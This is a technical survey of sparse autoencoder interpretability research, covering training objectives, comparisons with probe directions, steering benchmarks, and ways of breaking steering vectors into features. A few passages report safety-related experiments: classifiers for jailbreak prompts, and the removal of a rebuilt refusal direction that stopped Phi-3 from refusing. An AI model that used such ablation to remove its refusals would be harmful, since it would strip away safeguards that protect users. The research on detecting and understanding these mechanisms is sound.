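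Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, showed the problem in two-layer transformers trained on three artificial languages whose grammars they knew exactly: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. In the arithmetic model, one SAE feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression. If the model counted with that feature, fixing it at a high value should make the model write a single expression and stop. They fixed it at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum. In the four examples they report, the sequences needed one, two, four and eight more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many each time. Other features may have carried the same count, so the test shows only that the model didn't depend on this one. A feature for adjectives in the English model had essentially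 no effect either.

The researchers then added a term to the SAE's loss to encourage causal features. Let f₁ and f₂ be the lists of feature strengths on two similar tokens, g the function that turns such a list into the model's logits, and t a random number between 0 and 1. The term is

|g(t f₁ + (1 − t) f₂) − (t g(f₁) + (1 − t) g(f₂))|²

The term is zero when mixing the features of two tokens gives the same mixture of their outputs. With this term, changing the adjective feature shifted the parts of speech in the model's sentences as the grammar predicts, since only nouns can follow an adjective. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the shift became noticeable.

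The term rewards linear effects rather than large ones, so a feature with no effect satisfies it perfectly. This probably explains why the features the SAE found were for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible next words are the same wherever they occur. The words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, so the model needs attention, which is far less linear. In the bracket and arithmetic languages, where the model has to keep count, the term produced no such features.

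### Training on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction error from the loss. They replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities p̂ with the original ones, p:

KL(p̂, p) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

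Different activations can produce the same output. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of an activation's two entries. For the activation (1, 2), the reconstructions (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all have a KL divergence of zero, so we can't infer from the loss which directions the model normally uses.

Something similar happened in GPT-2 small. In layer 6, reconstructions from the SAE trained on downstream effects were on average only 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for an ordinary SAE. Later layers normalise their inputs, which hides much of the difference. Activations in those layers also drifted much further from their original values, and SAEs trained this way with different random seeds learned quite different features.

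A second version of the loss therefore adds a penalty for errors in every later layer j:

KL(p̂, p) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) + c Σⱼ |x̂⁽ʲ⁾ − x⁽ʲ⁾|²

Here x⁽ʲ⁾ is the activation in the unmodified model, x̂⁽ʲ⁾ is the activation when the model runs on the reconstruction, and c is a constant. With this penalty, later activations stayed about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE, and different seeds again gave similar features. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts. The unmodified GPT-2's loss on this text is 3.139.

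| Trained on | L0 | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At layer 10, the ordinary SAE had 593 features that helped reconstruct a quantity the model hardly used. These features formed a cluster pointing away from the direction along which activations vary most, while the SAE trained on output and later layers had only two such features. Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's value along that direction with a value from other text, at every position except the first. The output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 highest-variance directions.

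End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training. The version with later layers had automated interpretability scores no lower than those of ordinary SAEs, and higher in some comparisons.

End-to-end SAEs preserve the model's output better, but this does not show that their individual features matter more. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along individual features, end-to-end features were no more influential than ordinary ones. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction and added the KL term only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, this matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels. In a related test, a rank-two adjustment to a finished SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning all of them. Such an adjustment can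 move decoder directions only within the same two dimensions, so much of the gain seems to come from a simple correction rather than a new dictionary.

### Choosing features by their gradients

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction loss and changed how a TopK SAE chooses its active features. Their gradient SAE ranks features by

aᵢ × (1 + β|dᵢ · ∇ℓ|)

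where aᵢ is feature i's raw score, dᵢ is its decoder direction, ℓ is the model's next-token loss and β is a constant. The k features with the highest values stay active, at their original strengths aᵢ. The second part, aᵢ × |dᵢ · ∇ℓ|, is the size of the feature's attribution, so a weak feature can stay active if the loss is sensitive to it.

In this example, β is 100 and the SAE may keep two features.

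| Feature | Raw score | Size of gradient along it | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the passage | 5 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Position in the paragraph | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Negation | 1.5 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Quotation | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |

TopK keeps topic and position, while the gradient rule keeps topic and negation. If the four directions are at right angles, the gradient rule has a larger squared reconstruction error, 17 compared with 3.25 for TopK. But the estimated change in the model's loss is smaller for the gradient rule, only 0.01 compared with up to 0.085 for TopK.

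During training, the decoder adapts to the features that the rule keeps, and most of the drop in reconstruction quality disappears. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and damaged the model's predictions slightly less. Gradient SAEs also had fewer permanently inactive features (34% versus 43% at an L0 of 32). Three human raters found gradient and TopK SAE features about equally interpretable, and end-to-end SAE features slightly less so.

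The largest gain was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added each feature's direction to activations and measured how much probability moved to the tokens it points to. On average, gradient SAE features moved more than five times as much probability to these tokens as TopK features did, and other tokens gained less. The strongest features had about the same effect in both SAEs, but fewer gradient SAE features had no effect, which raised the average. This suggests that the rule finds more of the model's influential directions without exaggerating them. But like the output score that Arad and colleagues used, this test misses features that act through later features.

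The rule also makes the choice of active features depend partly on text the model hasn't reached, because the next-token loss depends on which token comes next. This could explain some of the improvement in predictions, though not directly the steering result, which doesn't use gradients. The flat regions around GPT-2's activations could also distort the rule's choice of features, as they can distort attribution.

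### Making the links sparse

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, targeted the connections between features. They trained two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input x and one on its output y, with the loss

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

MSE is the mean squared error, and Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output feature i changes with input feature j on a given token. The Jacobian lens instead averages over many tokens and measures effects at the end of the model. With 32,000 features on each side, J has about a billion entries, but only the k² entries linking the k active features on each side can be non-zero. For k = 32 that is 1,024 entries, which makes the calculation practical. Training the pair takes about as long as training two ordinary SAEs.

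At a moderate λ, the Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large links than ordinary SAEs, similar interpretability scores and only slightly worse reconstructions. At higher λ, quality fell, almost entirely in the output SAE. To check that the slopes hold for larger changes, Farnik and colleagues also lowered input features by 1 (their median strength was 2.5). In 97.7% of pairs, the slope predicted the change in the output feature almost exactly.

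They also tested a model with random weights, the control that had cast doubt on interpretability scores. Links were sparser in the trained model, and the Jacobian penalty helped more there. So the sparse links at least partly reflect something the model learned.

Jacobian SAEs should make a circuit easier to follow, but there is little reason to expect their features to be more influential, because the penalty discourages broad connectivity. A feature that changes fifty output features at a rate of 0.1 each adds fifty times as much to the penalty as a feature that changes one at the same rate, and a feature that affects no output features adds zero.

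Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested the links between two SAEs' features in a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters. They removed the links, starting with the least important, and measured how quickly the model's output deteriorated. Jacobian SAEs did 8.5% better than TopK SAEs overall, but they did worse in the first and last layers and could not be trained effectively across a whole transformer block. A rival design, in which each layer's dictionary includes the features of all earlier layers, did about 60% better than TopK on a score that divides by the number of possible links. Dividing by possible links favours this design because its dictionaries are larger, and across MLP blocks its undivided score was worse in three of four layers.

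### Follow-up and adoption

A 2026 method combines training on the output with training on links. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the last layer's features on the model's output, then work backwards. Each earlier layer learns to predict the next layer's features, with the loss

|ẑ − z|²

where z lists the next layer's feature strengths on the real activation and ẑ lists their strengths on the predicted one. Kaneko and colleagues steered eight small models towards positive or negative sentiment and towards true answers. They set the strength of steering so that every method changed the output by the same KL divergence. Their method came first in 15 of 16 comparisons, and end-to-end SAEs beat ordinary SAEs in all 16.

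This is compatible with the negative result on GPT-2. Lee and Heimersheim measured how far a push of a given size moves the output. Kaneko and colleagues fixed how far the output moves and measured how much of that movement was in the intended direction. They also steered by adding a weighted mixture of many features at every layer, so their result is evidence about whole dictionaries rather than single features.

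At scale, only end-to-end training has made some headway, as a brief finishing step. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe Google's public collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. They trained on reconstruction first, and then fine-tuned "a select few" with a version of Karvonen's method:

(MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

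The factor α rescales the KL term to match the size of the reconstruction error, so β sets the balance between the two. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection, it named nested dictionaries, not end-to-end training, as the notable advance. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses KL fine-tuning only in a side experiment. No comparable release seems to use gradient or Jacobian SAEs.

One reason is that end-to-end training takes more compute. Ordinary training can run the model only up to the layer of interest, then store the activations, shuffle them and reuse them for many SAEs. End-to-end training has to run the whole model forwards and backwards for each SAE. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, the activations can take up to 48 times as much compute as in ordinary training.

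### Are these the model's own units?

Bricken and colleagues used a feature's effect on the output as an independent check, but end-to-end training optimizes for effects on the output, so the check is no longer independent. Braun and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance. That is a fair defence of the goal, but as the example with (1, 2) shows, many different dictionaries can account for the same performance.

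Measurements that the loss didn't include give better evidence. One is agreement between seeds, which counts against training on the output alone and in favour of adding later layers. Another is performance on other tasks, where Karvonen found that full end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower than ordinary ones on causal editing, absorption and other benchmarks, even though they preserved the output about equally well. Karvonen suggests that these SAEs may be faithful to a model that is itself more tangled than the benchmarks assume, or that training on unshuffled text may have hurt them. There is no evidence yet for the first explanation. In a fine-tuning experiment, a batch 16 times larger should have reduced the second problem but made little difference.

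Training on downstream effects also keeps the ordinary loss's bias against directions that rarely matter. The KL divergence is an average over the training text, so a direction that matters a great deal on one token in a million contributes almost nothing to it. An SAE trained end to end on web text would therefore probably still lack a good refusal feature.

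## How do SAE features compare with probe directions?

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can find a direction for it without an SAE. All it takes is a set of labelled examples, some with the concept and some without. One method trains a linear classifier, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as

σ(w · x + c)

Here x is the activation and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and c to fit the labels, and w is the probe direction. The other method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it:

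μ₊ − μ₋

The difference in means and the classifier's direction can be far apart. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activation and formality adds (t, t), where t varies widely between texts. If examples with and without the concept are equally formal on average, the difference in means is (1, 0). The classifier does best with (1, −1), because formality then cancels out and the score is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. But (1, −1) equals two units of the concept minus one unit of formality, so steering along it would also make the text less formal. An SAE feature has separate directions for reading and writing. In the absorption example, the "animal" feature read along (1, −1) and wrote along (1, 0).

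Difference in means can instead pick up other properties that correlate with the concept. If the examples with the concept are also more formal, by 0.5 on average, it gives (1.5, 0.5), and steering along that direction also adds formality. The classifier still finds (1, −1). Either method can also find a direction that no later layer uses, since the labels only record what the text contains.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared detection and steering of truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models. The best direction for detecting a concept was never the best for steering it, and steering favoured directions closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference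 in means, but the gain shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched.

The template lens is a probe direction corrected for covariance and, under idealised conditions, also an average gradient. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but a gradient describes the effect of small changes to an activation. Steering makes large changes, which may move the activation far outside its normal range along a direction in which it hardly varies.

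### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of probe direction with SAE features on 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote passages containing each concept, and the methods that needed labels got 144 examples per concept. The detection test included hard cases, such as passages that used the same word in another sense. Its score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

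To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. The judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. They chose the steering strength for each direction on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

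| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Classifier weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The two probe directions, difference in means and classifier weights, detected concepts equally well, but difference in means steered the model more than twice as well. SAE features steered better than classifier weights but worse than difference in means.

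Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, which should have favored the SAEs, but many of the descriptions were poor. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose features instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs contained good detectors that the descriptions had not identified. Steering did not improve, which is another sign that the feature that best detects a concept is not necessarily good for steering.

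ReFT-r1 is the most informative row for causal influence. Its direction is trained to make the model write the desired responses, so we would expect it to steer well. But like the SAE feature, it is a single direction in the same layer, and it scored more than three times as high. For most concepts, the SAE feature was far from the best available steering direction. The benchmark tunes the strength of each intervention separately, so it does not show which direction has more effect at equal strength.

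### Better-chosen features

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had used the wrong features, and that filtering by output score fixed much of the problem. Work from 2026 supports their claim about the wrong features more than the one about filtering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced machine-written feature descriptions with human labels. They took the tags that users gave their own questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums and matched them to the SAE features whose activity best predicted them. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the best-matched features. On several forums, this scored about as high as the 0.6 that AxBench had reported for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small adjustment to its weights. Prompting still scored higher. Dropping the output score from the feature selection made only a modest difference, and very sparse SAEs did not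 steer much better than denser ones.

The comparison favors the SAEs because it leaves out concepts without a well-matched feature. The LoRA score also came from a different list of concepts, and prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, so the new ones may have been easier. Still, the result shows that some SAE features can effectively steer the concept in their label, and that detection can find these features if the labels are good.

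The output score did worse in a test on AxBench's own concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge whether a feature would steer, based on what activates the feature and how it affects the output. The researchers plotted the average steering score against the share of concepts each filter kept, and compared the areas under the curves. The new filter's area was 30.5% larger than the output score's and 23.2% larger than that of no filter, which puts the output score about 6% below no filter. This test used Gemma-2-2B, while Arad and colleagues ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, so the value of the output score may depend on the model.

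Gradient-based attribution is a better way to choose features for steering than correlation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by the size of a regression coefficient, a measure of association, and then steered with them. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects, and in 21–50% of cases, depending on the setting, they had the opposite sign. Attribution predicted the correct sign for all 380 of these features when steering by two standard deviations, and for 379 when steering by ten.

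*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with many similar decoder directions nearby change behaviour at lower steering strengths than isolated features do. Steering along one of these features also steers along its neighbours, which often promote the same behaviour. That may be why *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that combining similar features improved steering. Some of the effect attributed to one feature may therefore come from the whole cluster.

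### Detecting concepts with few or bad labels

An SAE computes its feature strengths from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. With plenty of good labels, a classifier trained on the raw activation should be hard to beat. SAE features might still help when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to fit noise.

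In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines or basketball players. They used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best one can easily be fooled by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once from five ordinary methods and once from those five plus SAE classifiers, and compared the two choices on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE classifiers slightly lowered average test performance.

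The SAEs had no meaningful advantage under harder conditions either, when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. They also flipped up to half of the labels at random. This corrupts the validation data too, so they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and the SAE classifier did no better on average.

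SAE classifiers were worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in their French translations. The feature did not activate on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE features when it used each feature's highest strength in the text instead of its strength on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced this, with the share of datasets on which SAE classifiers won rising from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifier could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against blaming every disagreement in this literature on weak baselines, because the studies also differ in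 their features, classifiers and ways of combining tokens.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on a single safety task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They trained classifiers on one group of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and tested them on different ones. They had expected a few SAE features to generalise better than a dense classifier, which can pick up accidental patterns in the training set. The dense classifier scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

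Reconstruction error caused part of the problem. A dense classifier trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost 0.002 of AUC on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The rest is harder to explain. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE may have failed to learn the concepts that make it up.

The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and made research on them a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a wider move towards methods that researchers can test on concrete tasks. He cited work at Anthropic in which simple steering had outperformed more complex techniques.

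Artificial data can separate the two explanations, because the researcher knows the underlying features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used 2 million activations to train classifiers to detect the 4,096 most common features. Their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The labels matched the underlying features exactly, so the gap can't come from labels for concepts that the data doesn't contain, and at least some of it comes from the SAE.

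Newer SAEs have done little to close the gap. The designs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier ones on SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, but were only marginally better on the 113 datasets. The second result probably deserves more weight, because Chanin (2026) audited the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found the version of probing that uses those datasets the most reliable. Even that version was poor at distinguishing variants of one design. Two SAEBench tests that intervene on features failed the audit, and Chanin recommends against using them.

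A detection test gives little evidence about whether SAE features are causally central, because it never changes the model's activations. It can show that a dictionary lacks a clean feature for a concept, but a dictionary could fail every detection test and still contain the directions that later layers use most.

### A task with known parts

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares the causal effects of SAE features and supervised directions in GPT-2 small, using a task that earlier researchers had already traced through the model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Its answer depends on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

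For each value of an attribute, the supervised direction is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately

overall average + u(single name = Mary) + u(repeated name = John) + u(order = Mary first)

To change Mary to Anna, the researchers subtract u(single name = Mary) and add u(single name = Anna). The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does when they insert the activation from a prompt that contains Anna. These edits worked well, so the supervised directions gave the researchers a standard to compare SAEs against.

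For SAEs, Makelov and colleagues mostly limited each edit to removing one feature and adding one. An SAE could get around this limit by learning a separate feature for every combination of names and order, because swapping one such feature for another would replace the whole activation. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The original ReLU SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised directions. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised directions, and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, came somewhat less close. An SAE with its decoder frozen at random directions did much worse, so the learned directions mattered more on this task than in some of Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

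These are the best results for SAEs against a supervised standard, but the conditions were favourable. The successful SAEs were trained only on prompts from this task, and the TopK version had three active features, one for each attribute. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know which prompts or how many active features to use. SAEs of the original design trained on general web text did worse still. The experiment shows that an SAE can find directions the model uses when the data and L0 suit the task, but it is much weaker evidence about public SAEs trained on general text.

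### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of the negative results are less damaging to SAEs because they come from tasks where the researcher names the concept at the start, such as detection, steering and unlearning. Many methods can find a direction for a concept once it has been named. SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that the researcher can't name in advance, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. A supervised probe can't be trained on a concept that nobody has thought of yet, because there are no labelled examples of it.

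Both of the negative probing studies include cases of this kind. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so they cleaned the data, which probably helped the dense classifier too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that disagreed with many labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was much more accurate than logistic regression.

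But neither kind of discovery required an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that when logistic regression disagreed with a sentence's label, the label was usually wrong. In another dataset, they found an accidental pattern by running an ordinary classifier over general text and reading the passages that scored highest. However, a classifier's single direction may blend several patterns, which an SAE can list separately.

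Peng and colleagues make a good case that SAEs are useful for generating hypotheses, and they accept that SAEs may also become competitive on known concepts. But any one SAE gives an incomplete list of hypotheses, since SAEs trained with different seeds learn partly different features. Showing that the model uses a candidate feature also requires an intervention, and for that a supervised direction for the new concept may work better than the feature that suggested it.

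### Writing a steering vector as a sum of features

SAEs might explain supervised directions rather than compete with them. Many steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to activations, are differences in means. If an SAE could break one into a short list of features, the list might show why the vector works and which parts of it cause side effects.

There is an exact relation between the two. Every activation is the SAE's offset b, plus its active features, plus a reconstruction error. Averaging over each class and subtracting gives

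μ₊ − μ₋ = Σᵢ (f̄ᵢ₊ − f̄ᵢ₋) dᵢ + (average error₊ − average error₋)

where f̄ᵢ₊ and f̄ᵢ₋ are feature i's average strengths with and without the behaviour. The offset cancels. The coefficients can be negative, and part of the vector may lie in the errors, which no feature describes.

Running the steering vector through the encoder does not give these coefficients. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which they built for Gemma-2-2B from 340 pairs of prompts. The encoder's strongest feature was number 4888, at 95.0, but the same feature was also the strongest, at 89.1, when they gave the encoder a vector of zeros. Four of the top five features were the same for both vectors.

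These features come from the encoder's offsets. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888's encoder direction, whatever the text. The SAE has learned an offset of about +86 to cancel it, so the feature's raw score is usually near zero. Making a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another removes this shared component but leaves the offset, which makes the feature look strongly active. Scaling the vector up to the length of a normal activation doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the shared component.

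Negative coefficients are a more basic problem. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour. An SAE can't assign a negative strength, so these features appear absent. It may also activate a different feature in their place. For example, feature 14004 was active mainly on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but its cosine with feature 14004 was −0.82. If a steering vector is −2 times the direction (1, 0), a feature pointing along (−0.82, 0.57) gets a score of 1.64, even though the vector wasn't made from it.

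Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations for the two sets of prompts separately, then subtracting the feature strengths. This gives the coefficients in the formula above, but both reconstructions have errors. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds steering directions in a similar way, from the features whose average strength rises most between a neutral text collection and one showing the behaviour. This avoids the offset problem but leaves out every feature whose strength falls. If other behaviours resemble corrigibility, those could be half of the relevant features.

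Another approach skips the encoder and uses gradient pursuit to search for a few decoder directions that add up to the steering vector. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Two features were enough to rebuild its refusal direction. The passages that activate them most suggest that both are related to refusal, and one seems active mainly on apologies. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model's activations stopped refusals better than removing the original, without reducing accuracy on general knowledge questions. Subtracting average feature strengths, a method Mayne and colleagues later proposed, picked out the same two features.

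This is the most encouraging case, but it is fragile. The researchers tested only 100 requests with a single safety judge, and they warn that the original direction, recovered from another person's modified copy of the model, may not have been the best one. The same method did much worse on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In Phi-3 the rebuilt vector was weaker than the original, and in two Gemma models they found no small set of features that reproduced the effect.

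Much of the original vector may also be unnecessary. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the small J-space part of a concept's direction had far more effect for its size than the rest, so a few well-chosen features could outperform a complete reconstruction. Mayne and colleagues cite an earlier case in GPT-2 XL where removing features that looked irrelevant sometimes improved steering.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the mismatch by training an SAE on steering vectors instead of activations and leaving out the offsets. The SAE represents each vector as a sum of a few learned directions with positive coefficients, and a direction that suppresses something can have its own entry in the dictionary. But the dictionary describes how a collection of steering vectors is built, and a direction could appear in it because many of the vectors came from labelled examples with the same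 flaw. Its entries therefore need the same causal tests as any other feature.

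## Do features combine into larger units?

Two features were enough to rebuild Phi-3's refusal direction, so a single direction that matters for behaviour can correspond to several features. Features can belong together in at least four ways, and researchers look for each with a different method.

| Relation | Example | How researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| One feature is a special case of another | "Dog" and "animal" | Check whether the narrow feature is active only when the broad one is, and whether their directions are related |
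| Features occur in the same texts | "Stadium" and "goalkeeper" | Measure how well one feature's activity predicts the other's |
| Features cover parts of one shape | Seven features for the days of the week | Find features that are active together or exclude one another, then plot activations in the space they span |
| Features do the same job in a circuit | Several features that help copy an earlier word | Compare their inputs and outputs, then ablate them together |

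Features can be related geometrically without being active together. For example, the features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" can lie on the same circle without ever being active on the same token.

### Breaking features down

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAE features could be the basic units of a model. They define canonical units as a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided into smaller parts. They mainly studied SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

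Moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller SAE is complete. In one such test, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the smaller SAE's 768 features. Adding unmatched features usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Adding a feature that closely matched an existing one usually made the reconstructions worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

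Researchers tested whether features divide by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

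Many of these parts resembled features that an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features had learned from GPT-2's activations. Larger SAEs therefore seem to learn some new features and many combinations of features found in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its lists of parts are far from complete. The experiment also compared directions and descriptions without changing the model's activations, so it does not show whether later layers respond to "scientist" within the Einstein direction or only to the direction as a whole.

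### General features and their special cases

An ordinary SAE has no reason to keep a broad feature once narrower ones cover its cases. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, gave it one by training several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next. Apart from a term that revives inactive features, the loss is

Σₘ |x − x̂ₘ|²

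where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only, and the sum runs over a few sizes m. The first features have to reconstruct activations without help from the later ones, which favours general features.

In the earlier example of absorption, dogs have the activation (1, 1) on 5% of tokens, and other animals have (1, 0) on 20%. Suppose the smaller nested dictionary has one feature and the larger has two.

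| First feature | Error with one feature | Error with both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal", active on all animals | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| "Animal", inactive on dogs | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| "Animal" tilted towards "dog", (0.99, 0.12) | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Under the nested loss, absorption still saves one active feature on every dog token, but it doubles the error. The nested loss therefore reduces absorption, but it also slightly tilts the best first feature, which is the hedging error that affects narrow dictionaries.

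In artificial data with a known hierarchy, a standard SAE's broad features switched off whenever a narrower one was active, while those of the Matryoshka SAE stayed on. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption and did better on probing and on removing chosen concepts, with slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that every training run will find the same features.

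Nesting also doesn't record which narrow feature belongs to which broad one. Researchers usually infer this from coverage, the share of the narrow feature's active tokens on which the broad feature is also active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) showed that coverage can be high even when the features are unrelated. One feature active on about 20% of tokens had no clear meaning, yet it covered many narrower features because it was active so often. Another was mostly active on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but was also weakly active wherever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active.

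They therefore added a second condition. They trained a probe to detect when the narrow feature is active, took its direction d*, and scored the pair as

min(d* · d_narrow, d* · d_broad)

where d_narrow and d_broad are the two decoder directions. The political feature scored low with the time feature, while two features for particular kinds of time scored high.

The score depends on the kind of probe, though. Suppose "animal" points along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). A classifier that cleanly separates dogs from everything else, including other animals, points along (0, 1), so "animal" scores zero even though every dog is an animal. A difference-in-means probe would give "animal" a positive score.

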